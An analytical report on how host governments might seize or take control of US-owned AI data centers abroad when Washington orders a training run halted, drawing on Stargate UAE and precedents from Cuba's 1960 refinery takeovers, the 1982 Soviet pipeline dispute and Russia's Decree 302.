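# Host-state seizure of foreign-owned data centers in a crisis

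## A US-owned data center abroad and who controls each part of it

In a host-state seizure, the government of the country where a data center stands (the host state) takes control of it from a foreign company. Lawyers call the country whose law governs the company the home state, which here is the United States. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated that US companies operate 48% of non-US data center projects by investment value, counting planned sites and using public data up to the third quarter of 2024.

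Analysts discuss seizure as something a government might try. In Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that Washington could withdraw the licenses that let Gulf states buy American chips. In response, he said, the Gulf states could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers, or "even try to seize control of the chips." Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) raises a similar but more gradual concern that if enough American computing moves abroad, host governments could use it as leverage over US decisions in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis.

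In the case considered here, an American company is training an AI model in a data center abroad. The training run, meaning the computation that produces or improves the model, takes weeks or months. Partway through, the US government sends the company a halt order, which tells it to stop the computation. The host government objects, perhaps because it paid for part of the site and expects to use the model, or because it will not let a foreign government shut down machines on its territory without having a say. The company now has contradictory instructions from two governments, and only the host government has police near the site.

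### What a government might want from the site

A host government could seize a data center for any of four reasons: to continue the run, to stop it, to use the chips for something else, or to hold the site as a bargaining asset. It would need very different things to achieve each one.

Stopping the run is easiest, because the host government only has to cut the electricity. It might do this if it suspects that the company is ignoring the halt order, or if it fears the model itself. Holding the site as a bargaining asset is only slightly harder. Officials do not need to understand the machines, but they have to keep the company out and the equipment intact until the US government offers something in return.

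Using the chips for other work, such as a national model or a military project, is harder. It requires engineers who can administer the cluster, steady power and cooling, and machines that still accept commands from whoever now holds them. Continuing the original training run also requires the training code, the data and a recent checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the run's state that engineers can resume from. A government with working chips but no readable checkpoint can start a new run but can't resume the old one.

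The aims also interfere with one another. Officials who cut the power to stop a run may make it harder for anyone to continue it. Officials who want the run to continue have to act before the company carries out the halt order, and a company that expects a seizure has a reason to lock its systems early. A government that seizes a site and finds it cannot operate it may also change its aim and use the site to bargain.

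### The parts of a site

Possession of a data center is easier to discuss one part at a time. In *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, network engineer Sergio Cruzes (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which is formal ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to see what a system is doing, decide what it should do next and make that happen. The paper applies the distinction to regions and nations, but it works just as well for a single building, where the legal owner and the person who can start a job on the machines may live on different continents.

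The cooling system comes with the land and the building. Cooling matters more for AI than for older kinds of computing, because air alone cannot cool a rack of equipment that draws more than roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts, a level that Cruzes describes as common in AI clusters. Operators therefore pipe liquid close to the chips, and whoever controls the pumps can disrupt the computation. Electricity comes from outside power stations over transmission lines, and from backup generators on the site. Fiber lines link the site to the rest of the world. Inside, thousands of chips depend on a much denser network to work together as a single training cluster.

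The chips are the most expensive part, and some forms of them can be moved. Brookings says thieves could smuggle standalone processors such as Nvidia's H100, while some other designs are much harder to steal. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, played down the danger in May 2025, saying that AI hardware was "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase" (The National, 2025). Both were discussing illicit diversion. A government that openly controlled the site could take the chips away by truck without hiding them, so their bulk would be a smaller obstacle, but it would have to rebuild everything around them.

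The remaining parts are mostly information. The control plane is the software that grants access to the machines, assigns jobs to them and manages keys, and companies often host it off-site. The keys are cryptographic secrets that unlock encrypted storage and let administrators prove their identity. The model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model, but an encrypted copy is unusable without the key.

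The staff fall into two groups with little overlap. Technicians at the site maintain the electrical plant and the cooling and replace failed parts. The engineers who manage the cluster and the training run can do much of their work remotely, and a host government may have no way to reach them.

The commercial arrangement determines who initially holds these parts. A US company may own and run the site. A local company may own the site, and perhaps the chips, while a US company (the operator) runs the machines day to day. Or a US company may rent space, power and cooling in a local landlord's building and install its own machines there (colocation). The table shows the usual division of control, though a contract can change any line of it.

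| Part | US-owned and US-operated | Host-owned and US-operated | US tenant in a local building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | US company, by purchase or long lease | Local company or the state | Local landlord |
| Building and cooling | US company | Local company | Local landlord |
| Outside power supply | Local utility | Local utility | Local utility |
| Backup power | US company | Local company | Local landlord |
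| Outside network | Mostly local carriers | Mostly local carriers | Mostly local carriers |
| Network between the chips | US company | US operator | US tenant |
| Chips | US company | Local company, US operator or both | US tenant |
| Control plane | US company | US operator | US tenant |
| Keys | US company or its customer | US operator or its customer | US tenant or its customer |
| Model weights | Company that trains the model | Company that trains the model | Company that trains the model |
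| Site technicians | US company and its contractors | Local company, with some operator staff | Landlord, with some tenant staff |
| Cluster engineers | US company | US operator | US tenant |

Locals control the outside power supply under every arrangement, so a host government can probably stop a run without seizing anything. It may not be able to continue one, even where locals own the building, the land and the chips, because the American company normally keeps the control plane and the cluster engineers. However, some cloud contracts for government customers give local parties the keys or a separate copy of the control plane, and a host government with such a contract would be in a much better position to continue a run.

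### Stargate UAE

Different parties control different parts of Stargate UAE, an AI cluster near Abu Dhabi. The 1-gigawatt cluster is the first phase of the UAE-US AI Campus, which is planned to cover about 26 square kilometers and hold up to 5 gigawatts of data centers, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

The partners described their roles in a joint announcement, SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company, builds the cluster, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco provides security and connectivity. The US government also wanted American companies to operate the site. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that American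 companies would run the data centers. The National reported that he also wrote on X that Washington would authorize advanced sites abroad only with operators it had approved. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the partners developed their agreement in close coordination with the US government.

The physical side appears to be entirely Emirati. G42 is paying for the buildings, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Khazna, a data center company majority-owned by G42, is doing the construction. In August 2026, Khazna executive Greg Jasmin said the company expected to hand over capacity to its customers before the end of the year. He added that the campus also depends on infrastructure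 outside Khazna's buildings, including "the power generation, the transmission, the distribution to the site," as Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) quotes him. State-backed companies plan that power supply, and The National reports that two of them, Taqa and Ewec, are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant specifically for data centers.

Ownership of the chips is less certain. Nellis, reporting for Reuters in 2025, expected about 100,000 Nvidia chips in the first phase, but the partners did not name an owner for them in their announcement. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in its directory of large data centers, lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user. The same entry cites reported export agreements under which "G42 and/or Oracle" could acquire 100,000 advanced chips a year, which leaves the buyer open. The U.S.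 Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announces a separate approval for G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. An Emirati company can therefore lawfully own such chips, but the approval does not settle who owns the ones in this cluster.

As the operators, OpenAI and Oracle presumably hold the control plane, the keys and the weights. The joint announcement does not specify who holds them or how the two companies divide the operating work.

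If that picture is right, the state would have little left to seize except the operators' access to the machines, their contractual right to run them, and whatever OpenAI has stored there. The national security adviser already controls the company that builds and funds the site, state-backed firms supply the electricity, and G42 probably owns the chips. A dispute could begin with G42 shutting the operators out, without an official decree. Split ownership also makes the site less useful for bargaining. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion, and to whatever extent that money is Emirati, the government would be using its own property as leverage. OpenAI would lose computing capacity and perhaps data, which may be serious enough, but it would not lose the plant itself.

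This arrangement is still largely a plan. The partners aimed to have the first 200 megawatts running in 2026. In late October The National reported that it was unclear how far the work had progressed, and in November Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction, though its latest satellite image was a year old. The design of the wider campus may also change. After Iranian strikes damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, Reuters reported that the government was reworking the 5-gigawatt plan into a network of smaller sites, some of them underground.

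### Why both governments can claim authority

A chip in Abu Dhabi that runs a job for an American company is subject to two legal claims. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that occurs on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. Richardson and colleagues describe both as recognized bases of jurisdiction and call data center operators jurisdictional "hooks" because a government can use its authority over the operator to reach machines in another country. The United States and China already do this with data through laws that compel their companies to hand over records wherever they store them.

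International law has no settled rule for which of these claims prevails, but it is much stricter about enforcement. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. US marshals therefore cannot enter a data center in Abu Dhabi and shut it down. The US government has to work through the company, by threatening fines, refusing licenses or prosecuting executives within its reach, while the host government can act on the building directly. Richardson and colleagues argue more generally that a claim of jurisdiction gives a government control only through enforcement power, company cooperation and any agreements between the governments.

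An American company often holds a foreign data center through a local subsidiary. The host state can treat the subsidiary as its own national because it is incorporated under host law, but the subsidiary's directors answer to a parent company in the United States. Each government can therefore reasonably argue that the same managers must obey it.

The US government could base an order to halt a training run abroad on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it, which still apply to American technology after it leaves the country. A president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once he has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, that act allows him to block dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. The courts would have to decide whether either law supports an order to halt a training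 run, and the company might well obey before they ruled.

That guess about obedience has some support. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disagreed but complied, disabling both models for every customer. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban extended to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces the order to the 2018 act and identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license. A second letter on June 26 exempted some trusted partners from the license requirement for the more specialized model, and international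 access to the more widely used one returned on July 1. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

The episode is good evidence that an American developer will shut down a service worldwide, at short notice and under protest, when its government tells it to. It is weaker evidence about what would happen under a halt order, because the letter covered access to finished models and not training, Anthropic could comply from its own systems, and there was no data center for a host government to seize. Foreign governments did notice the episode. Woodward and Rogoyski record the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. A government that agrees has a reason to want the machines, or at least a say over them, before the next order arrives.

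### Temporary administration, requisition and expropriation

Host governments have more than one legal form for taking a site, and the choice affects what they get.

Under temporary administration, the state appoints a manager to exercise the owner's rights of control, while the owner keeps legal title. The state usually does this to a company, such as the local subsidiary that holds the data center. Shareholders keep their shares but lose the power to vote them or choose directors. The manager signs for the company, pays its employees and gives instructions under its contracts, so the business can keep operating with much the same staff. The manager gains control only of what the subsidiary had. If the US parent company holds the keys and runs the control plane, the appointment doesn't enable the manager to use either.

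Requisition is a state's compulsory use of private property for a limited time and a stated need, as when an army takes over trucks in wartime. The owner keeps title and normally has a claim to payment. A requisition order applies to particular things, so it could cover the building, the generators or a number of hours on the chips and leave the company's management in place. Some requisition laws also cover services, which would let officials order the site's technicians to stay at work.

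Expropriation occurs when a state takes property. In direct expropriation, title passes to the government or to someone it chooses. In indirect expropriation, the owner keeps title but loses control of the property or loses its value, and lawyers identify it by these effects rather than by what the government calls it. A temporary administration that never ends can become an indirect expropriation, as can a requisition that officials keep renewing.

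Temporary administration suits a government that wants something to trade, because it can hand the site back later. It also suits a government trying to continue a computing run, since the staff and suppliers stay under contract. Expropriation makes more sense for a government that intends to keep the chips permanently and accepts the dispute that will follow. None of the three measures fits Stargate UAE neatly, because the American companies there may own little that a decree could cover.

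Compensation depends partly on treaties. In a bilateral investment treaty (BIT), two states promise to protect each other's investors. Most BITs also provide for investor-state arbitration, in which the investor brings its own claim against the host state before an international tribunal. Older treaties of friendship, commerce and navigation (FCN treaties) also protect property but don't let investors bring arbitration claims themselves. A company covered only by an FCN treaty can sue in the host state's courts or try to persuade its home government to take up the case.

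## When Washington ordered American-owned plants abroad to stop

At least three times between 1960 and 1982, Washington pressed or ordered US-controlled companies abroad to refuse particular work that the host country wanted done. These disputes are closer precedents for a halt order than most seizures are, because the home state acted first and the host state had to respond. In many other cases, the host acts first, or the owner itself wants to close the plant, as Raytheon did in Sicily before the mayor of Palermo requisitioned its factory in 1968.

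### Cuba's oil refineries, 1960

When Fidel Castro came to power in January 1959, three foreign companies imported, refined and sold most of Cuba's oil. Esso and Texaco were American, and Shell was British and Dutch. In February 1960 Castro's government agreed to buy crude oil from the Soviet Union, and in May it asked the three companies to refine the crude, according to the CIA's secret survey *The Petroleum Industry in Cuba* (1962).

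Washington never formally ordered the companies to refuse. On May 31 Roy Rubottom, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, told a colleague that his department had left the decision to the companies but had let them know it would not object if they turned the Cubans down. He thought many of the oil executives had become "pretty soft" on the question, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation* (1960).

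Treasury Secretary Robert Anderson soon pressed Esso and Texaco more firmly to refuse to refine Soviet crude. *Letter From the Ambassador in Cuba* (1960), by US ambassador Philip Bonsal, relates what Esso's representative in Cuba told him about the meeting. Esso had assumed that Washington would stay neutral and had regarded refining the Soviet crude as inevitable. Anderson told the two companies that a refusal would be consistent with US policy toward Cuba and that they could agree on it together without violating antitrust law. He added that if Cuba took over one company's refinery to process Soviet oil, the other company could stop supplying its own crude. After this one conversation, both companies changed course and decided to refuse, without any legal order that a court could have reviewed.

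Shell's motives are less clear. Bonsal presumed that the British government was taking part in Shell's discussions in London. But John Profumo, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in July that Shell had simply informed the government of its decision shortly before acting on it. The government "did not think it appropriate to offer advice," according to Hansard (1960), the official record of Parliament.

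Cuba seized Texaco's refinery in Santiago first. Castro had ordered the state petroleum institute to take it over unless its operators accepted 25,000 barrels of Russian crude. They refused, and armed workers already had virtual control of the plant, according to a news agency report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. On June 29 a state engineer took charge of the refinery, and other officials went to the company's Havana offices with union leaders. Texaco's president in Cuba, Clifford Drake, signed the takeover document after recording his objection that it had no legal basis, according to OnCuba News. By July 2 the government also held the Esso and Shell refineries, and a Soviet tanker was due in Havana with 10,000 tons of crude, roughly one day's normal supply, according to *Castro Seizes Refineries*, another report in Papers Past.

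Cubans called this step an "intervention." It worked much like temporary administration, since the state ran the plants while the companies kept title. For the American companies it lasted less than four months, until Cuba confiscated the Esso and Texaco properties on October 25 under a decree that nationalized 164 US companies. Shell's refinery, by contrast, was still under intervention in early 1962 and had not been formally expropriated, although the state was running it and the neighboring Esso plant as a single complex.

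#### How the refineries ran without their owners

American officials and the companies expected the Cubans to struggle. Bonsal noted that Cuba normally held only 14 to 16 days' supply of crude. Texaco told Anderson that its largest Cuban plant could not run for more than 30 days without spare parts, which could come only from the United States, West Germany and possibly Britain or France. According to a second State Department memorandum, Anderson raised this on July 14 with Secretary of State Christian Herter, who agreed to look into keeping European suppliers from selling the parts.

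The refineries kept running anyway. In its 1962 survey, the CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc had delivered about 60,000 barrels of crude a day since the takeover, compared with imports of about 70,000 in 1959. It attributed a "moderate reduction" in throughput to corrosion and the loss of skilled personnel. The plants were designed for Venezuelan crude, which is low in salt and sulfur, and had no equipment to remove the extra salt in the Soviet oil.

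Some supplies were very hard to replace. The Cuban refineries used a platinum catalyst that only American companies made, and without enough of it they could not remove sulfur properly. For another catalyst, the Soviet version was unacceptable and the Dutch one substandard. The Soviet Union could not provide parts for the American-made instruments, but it could replace the instruments with its own. Canada supplied ball bearings for a pump. When the Cubans ran short of the lead compound that raises gasoline's octane rating, they added alcohol instead. They also recruited Alfonso Gutiérrez, a Mexican specialist who had worked with Mexico's state oil company and who headed Cuba's state petroleum institute until September 1961.

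Output later recovered, but its quality did not. *Cuban Supply and Demand of Crude Oil and Refined Petroleum Products*, a CIA paper of May 1963, estimated that the three refineries were processing 77,000 barrels of crude a day, more than Cuba had imported in 1959 and about 93% of their combined capacity. But the gasoline they made had an octane rating of only about 58, and the Soviet bloc was also shipping in about 17,000 barrels a day of refined products, including better gasoline.

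The CIA estimated these figures from outside Cuba, partly by counting shipments, and its analysts could not explain why the country was apparently using so much more fuel than before. If some of the crude went into storage, the refineries were processing less than the paper claims. But probably not much was stored, because aerial photographs showed seven new crude tanks of about 60,000 barrels each, which together would hold less than six days of supply.

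The former owners are still seeking compensation. In 1969 a US claims commission valued Exxon's confiscated Cuban property, which included the refinery and more than 100 service stations, at $71.6 million plus 6% annual interest from 1960. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that Exxon could pursue its lawsuit against Cuban state companies in American courts, but did not award it any money. Justice Brett Kavanaugh put the claim's value at more than $1 billion today, as Sherman (2026) reported in *Supreme Court OKs Exxon Mobil lawsuit over Cuban property seized*.

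### Fruehauf in France, 1965

A French court achieved something similar to Cuba's intervention in a much friendlier setting. The French truck maker Berliet ordered a large number of trailers and semi-trailers from Fruehauf-France, intending to export them to China. Fruehauf-France was a French company, but shareholders affiliated with Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned a majority of it, and US authorities began to investigate the sale, according to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, a case summary for law students.

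The US Treasury, which then enforced a near-total embargo on China, ordered the Detroit company to stop the deal. The American majority on the board had the votes to do so, but the French directors went to court. A French judge appointed a temporary administrator to run the French subsidiary so that it could fulfill the contract, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment.

A French court used a remedy from ordinary company law to suspend the shareholders' control, so the state didn't need to seize anything or make a political decision. The workforce, the factory and the customer stayed where they were. The appointment of a French administrator may even have been convenient for the parent company, because executives in Detroit could then truthfully tell the Treasury that they no longer had the power to stop the sale.

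A data center held through a local subsidiary could come under an administrator in much the same way, if the host state's company law allows it. But that administrator might have neither the keys nor the control plane, whereas the trailer maker's administrator took over a working factory and employees who knew how to build trailers.

### Dresser France and the Soviet pipeline, 1982

The largest of these disputes concerned a 3,500-mile pipeline that would carry Soviet gas from Siberia to Western Europe. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the Reagan administration opposed it mainly because it thought major allies would come to depend on Soviet gas and be vulnerable to threats to cut it off. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for the project.

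European manufacturers needed American-made rotors for the turbines that would drive the gas through the pipeline. They could still do part of the work because some rotors had already reached factories in Britain and Italy, and a French company had a license to make them. On June 18, 1982, Reagan closed these gaps by extending the ban to foreign subsidiaries of US companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under license, even if they had signed their contracts before the first sanctions. The US Commerce Department estimated that the extension affected 13 licensees and seven subsidiaries (Perlow 1983, *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*).

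The legal basis was the Export Administration Act of 1979, a forerunner of the 2018 act that Washington could use to order a halt. It let the president restrict exports by any person "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States." As Perlow points out, Congress had never defined those words, so it was arguable whether they covered a French company with an American parent. The courts never settled the question in this dispute.

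Dresser France faced the conflict first because its delivery date was the earliest. The company, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas, had agreed to supply 21 gas compressors and was making them with technology licensed from its parent, according to the law review note *Dresser Industries and the EAA*. Washington sent its instructions to stop through the parent. On July 22 the French prime minister's office announced that French companies had to honor their pipeline contracts, and on August 23 the French government issued a formal requisition order.

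The order was titled *ordre de réquisition de services*, a requisition of services, though it is often described as a seizure of the compressors. It directed the company to finish and deliver them. The French government could compel the existing managers and workers to do the job they were already doing, so it did not have to take the factory or install its own manager.

Dresser does not seem to have objected much to the French requisition. On the same day, the parent and its French subsidiary sued to stop the US government from imposing penalties over the shipment, according to an order by US District Judge Joyce Hens Green. The requisition probably served Dresser partly as legal protection, since it could argue that French law had left it no choice.

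The lawsuit did not stop the penalties. A different judge, Thomas Flannery, allowed them while the French were still waiting to load the ship, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *US readies pipeline penalties*. President François Mitterrand also faced criticism at home from the two main opposition groups. On August 26, three compressors went aboard under tight police supervision. That afternoon, the US Commerce Department revoked Dresser France's export licenses and barred it from any transaction involving US goods or technical data. According to *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S.*, a report in Papers Past, the freighter sailed from Le Havre for Riga, and the ban also covered Creusot-Loire, a main contractor for the pipeline.

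#### Cutting off the design data

Washington also tried remote denial, ordering Dresser Industries to restrict French engineers' access to design data in the parent company's computer, according to *Electronic Publishing and Information Flows*, a study of European and American disputes over data. This fits the August 26 order, which covered technical data as well as physical goods. The study also describes how an Austrian research institute lost a contract for access to Lockheed's Dialog database after US officials worried that Soviet researchers might use the connection.

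The Dresser episode is the nearest precedent for a parent company locking a foreign site out of its own systems during a dispute, but it is weak evidence. The account is secondhand and mentions no delay to the remaining compressors. Losing the design data couldn't have stopped the three that were already built, though it might have made later units harder to finish or repair. An AI company that revoked access to a data center's control plane, by contrast, would interrupt the work running there.

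#### What the penalties cost and how they ended

The penalties soon reached companies in four countries. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige estimated that Dresser France, Creusot-Loire, the British company John Brown and Italy's Nuovo Pignone would each lose between $75 million and $600 million in sales over three years. He expected American companies to lose about $600 million too. After the first orders, Reagan narrowed the ban to oil and gas equipment and technology. Officials worried about John Brown, which was already in financial trouble, and about embarrassing Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies.

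The dispute ended through diplomacy. On November 13 Reagan lifted the sanctions and announced a "substantial agreement" with the Europeans on trade and credit for the Soviet bloc. Three hours later the French foreign ministry denied that France was a party to it. The ban on Dresser France had lasted just over 11 weeks, and Washington had failed to stop the first shipment or keep the allies from supporting the pipeline.

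### Blocking statutes as a host's answer

Britain used a blocking statute instead of a requisition. Such a law forbids people or companies in the host state from obeying a particular foreign law or order. The Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 lets a British minister prohibit companies that do business in the United Kingdom from complying with foreign trade measures that threaten British commercial interests. In summer 1982 the government used it to order John Brown and several other companies to ignore the American ban.

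John Brown went ahead, and its equipment was soon on its way onto a Soviet freighter in Scotland, as Papers Past shows. Britain did not need police at the factory to enforce its order. The order gave managers a legal reason to do what their contract already required. Through it, Britain also told Washington that further penalties would mean a dispute with the British government as well as with one manufacturer.

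Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to sell seismic sensors to a French buyer for use in the Soviet Union, but refused to deliver them because of the American ban. The buyer sued, and in September 1982 the District Court of The Hague ordered Sensor to perform the contract. The judge found that Sensor was a Dutch company, and supported this with the 1956 FCN treaty between the Netherlands and the United States, which based a company's nationality on the law under which it was formed. The US government therefore could not rely on the nationality principle. The sale also lacked the kind of direct effect on American territory that might have justified the ban under the territorial principle.

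The Sensor case matters for data centers because the host government did not have to begin the dispute. A local customer that had paid for computing time could similarly ask a court to order the operator to keep providing it, and the court might impose daily fines until the operator complied. Officials could wait for the ruling and say they were only enforcing a contract.

The European Union adopted its own blocking statute in 1996, largely in response to the US Helms-Burton Act, which Exxon is now using against Cuba. The statute prohibits EU companies from complying with listed foreign laws, denies effect to foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue to recover their losses. The list, as updated in 2018, covered US sanctions on Cuba and Iran but not general US export controls, so the EU would have had to add the relevant law before the statute could apply to a halt order.

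A blocking statute also may not apply to the person who would stop a training run. The EU's statute covers companies incorporated in Europe, including an American company's local subsidiary, but not the American parent or an engineer the parent employs in California. If that engineer stops the run remotely, the subsidiary may not have violated the statute.

Even a company covered by the statute has to decide which government can hurt it more. In Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland (2021), the EU's highest court held that companies must obey the prohibition even without a specific order from an authority. It also held that national courts should consider whether enforcement would cause disproportionate economic losses. An AI developer could argue quite persuasively that it would, since the developer's access to chips, its executives and most of its assets are under American jurisdiction.

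### How far the precedents apply

The cases differ in how much pressure each side used and in how much the company wanted to continue.

| Case | What Washington did | What the company did | What the host did | Whether work continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esso and Texaco, Cuba, 1960 | Encouraged a refusal, without a formal order | Refused to refine Soviet crude and cut off supplies | Took over management, then title | Yes, with lower throughput at first and poorer fuel | Exxon was still seeking compensation in 2026 |
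| Fruehauf-France, 1965 | Ordered the US parent to stop a sale to China | Split between its American majority and French directors | Court put a temporary administrator in charge | The administrator's task was to fulfill the contract | Appeal court upheld the appointment |
| Dresser France, 1982 | Banned pipeline sales and restricted design data | Delivered under French orders and sued in the US | Requisitioned the company's services | Three compressors left for the Soviet Union | US export ban of about 11 weeks |
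| John Brown, Britain, 1982 | Banned pipeline sales | Went ahead with its delivery | Forbade it to obey the ban | Yes | Narrower US export ban, lifted in November |
| Sensor, Netherlands, 1982 | Banned sales by subsidiaries | Refused to deliver | Court ordered delivery at the buyer's request | The court required it to | Washington lifted the ban in November |

Allies as well as adversaries resisted Washington, although the allies used milder measures. No European government in these cases took ownership of a plant. The European governments wanted companies to complete particular contracts, and in 1982 they were also protecting jobs during a recession. AEG-Kanis, a German turbine maker, stood to lose an order worth 650 million marks, which put more than 1,000 jobs at risk.

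Host governments do not always resist. These disputes are famous because someone fought back, and a company that quietly obeyed Washington would have left much less of a record. Perlow mentions that in the Kennedy years the United States persuaded West Germany to cancel contracts to sell wide-diameter pipe for a Soviet pipeline. The measure survived in the German parliament by a very narrow margin. The Europeans in 1982 thought the American policy was wrong and that they were paying for it, but a government that shared Washington's fears about a particular AI model might help enforce the halt.

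The French cases are also weak evidence about a hostile seizure, because the local managers wanted to do the work. Fruehauf's French directors went to court to save the contract, and Dresser France had its parent company's support. Cuba is the only case here in which a host ran plants for years after the owners had cut off supplies. US officials had also discussed keeping European spare parts from Cuba, but it kept the plants running because another large power could provide crude oil and many of the replacement parts. A host government that took over an American AI cluster would need comparable help, perhaps from Chinese suppliers, or have to manage with what was already on the site.

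The nature of the work is a bigger difference. A finished compressor can leave the factory and run without further approval from Dallas, and the turbine makers could assemble as many machines as they had rotors in stock. But a training run stopped partway is unfinished, and an order like the French one could not make local technicians resume it if they lacked access to the software. A large cluster may also depend on its owner in other ways.

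The hosts in these cases also had weeks to respond. More than nine weeks passed between Reagan's June announcement and the French requisition, and about three weeks between the companies' refusal in Cuba and the takeover of Texaco's refinery. A remote operator could stop a training run before the host government knew about the halt order. To copy the French approach, officials would have to act in advance, for example by requiring local copies of checkpoints and local administrators with their own credentials. Otherwise they would be ordering the company to restart a run it had already stopped, which is harder to enforce.

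Still, the Cuban case is a reason to doubt an owner's prediction that a plant will soon fail without it. Texaco predicted failure within 30 days, yet the refineries were still running nearly three years later. Texaco probably knew its equipment well but underestimated the Cubans' willingness to accept poor fuel, improvised repairs and damage to the machinery. A government that seized a data center might likewise settle for much less than the owner would, such as using part of the cluster for a smaller model. That would not help much if the government wanted to finish the original run.

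## Russia's temporary administration of foreign companies

Since April 2023, Russia has taken control of foreign-owned power plants, breweries, dairies, supermarkets and factories, generally without claiming to own them. The method resembles Cuba's "intervention" in the oil refineries, but Cuba soon moved on to confiscation, whereas Russia has made temporary administration a standing procedure. President Vladimir Putin can extend it to another company by decree.

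### How Decree 302 works

Putin signed Decree 302, *On the Interim Administration of Certain Assets*, on April 25, 2023. He justified it as an urgent response to the United States and its allies, which he accused of unlawfully depriving Russia and its companies of their property. Germany, for example, had taken control of subsidiaries of the Russian energy companies Gazprom and Rosneft.

The president can impose temporary administration if a foreign state takes or restricts Russian property, or threatens to, but the legal grounds go well beyond retaliation and include threats to Russia's economic, energy or other security. The property must be in Russia and belong to someone connected with an "unfriendly" state, meaning one that has imposed sanctions. Citizenship, registration or the main place of business can establish the connection. The decree also covers companies that such a person controls.

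Earlier Russian proposals would have required a federal law or a court decision, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Russia Introduces New Rules Allowing Takeover of Assets* (2023), but Decree 302 requires neither. The president adds the owner's shares to a list attached to the decree, and the addition takes effect on publication. Owners usually get no warning, because presidential decrees tend to become public only on the day they take effect, according to ALRUD's *Interim administration in respect of certain Russian assets* (2023). The Federal Agency for State Property Management (Rosimushchestvo) then exercises the owner's powers unless the president names another manager.

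To control the company, the agency mainly needs to replace its chief executive, who by default holds the ultimate management powers in a Russian company. Cleary Gottlieb's *Tit for Tat Continues or Further Russian Countersanctions That Allow Nationalization* (2023) pointed out that a new chief executive could resume contracts that the subsidiary had suspended on its foreign parent's instructions. It predicted that Russia would target companies whose foreign shareholders gave instructions that disrupted the Russian economy. A subsidiary that stopped a training run because of a halt order could fit that description.

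Decree 139, signed the month before, is even closer to that situation, though it covers only defense work. It lets the authorities take control of any contractor or subcontractor, whoever owns it, that fails to perform a state defense contract. If Russia's armed forces had been paying for the computing, the government could have acted on the breach of contract alone.

Under Decree 302, the owner keeps title to the listed property. Rosimushchestvo must inventory the property and keep it safe, and may not sell it. The decree sets no time limit and does not provide for compensation, and only the president can end the administration.

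If the list contains only shares, the ban on sales stops the manager from selling them, but the company's new chief executive may still be able to spend its cash or sell its equipment. A parent company could in principle get back its shares in a subsidiary that no longer owned any chips.

Putin can also list physical property or "property rights" instead of a company's shares. Chips that an American tenant had installed in a local landlord's building would count as movable property. An operator's contract to run someone else's machines might count as a property right, which could matter at a site like Stargate UAE. In the cases below, though, Russia took shares or similar stakes, which gave it control of whatever the company had.

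The costs of administration come out of the property's income, which works for a brewery with steady sales. A seized data center would still have a very large electricity bill, but if its customers were abroad and stopped paying, it might have no income, and the host government would probably have to fund it.

### Fortum and Unipro, April 2023

Putin used the new power on April 25, the day he created it. He placed two stakes under temporary administration: about 98% of the Russian subsidiary of Fortum, a Finnish energy company, and the 83.73% of Unipro owned by Germany's Uniper. Their plants had a combined capacity of about 16 gigawatts, or 7% of the Russian electricity system, according to *The state takes control of Western companies in Russia* (2023), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. The next day, both companies had new directors who had been managers at Rosneft.

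Fortum said the appointment of a new chief executive confirmed that it had lost control, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia Fortum Uniper are first cos whose shares have been frozen*. Asia-Plus' *Putin signs decree on 'temporary control' of foreign assets* (2023) quotes Rosimushchestvo as insisting that the decree "does not deprive owners of their assets." But Rosimushchestvo acknowledged that the original owner no longer had the right to make management decisions.

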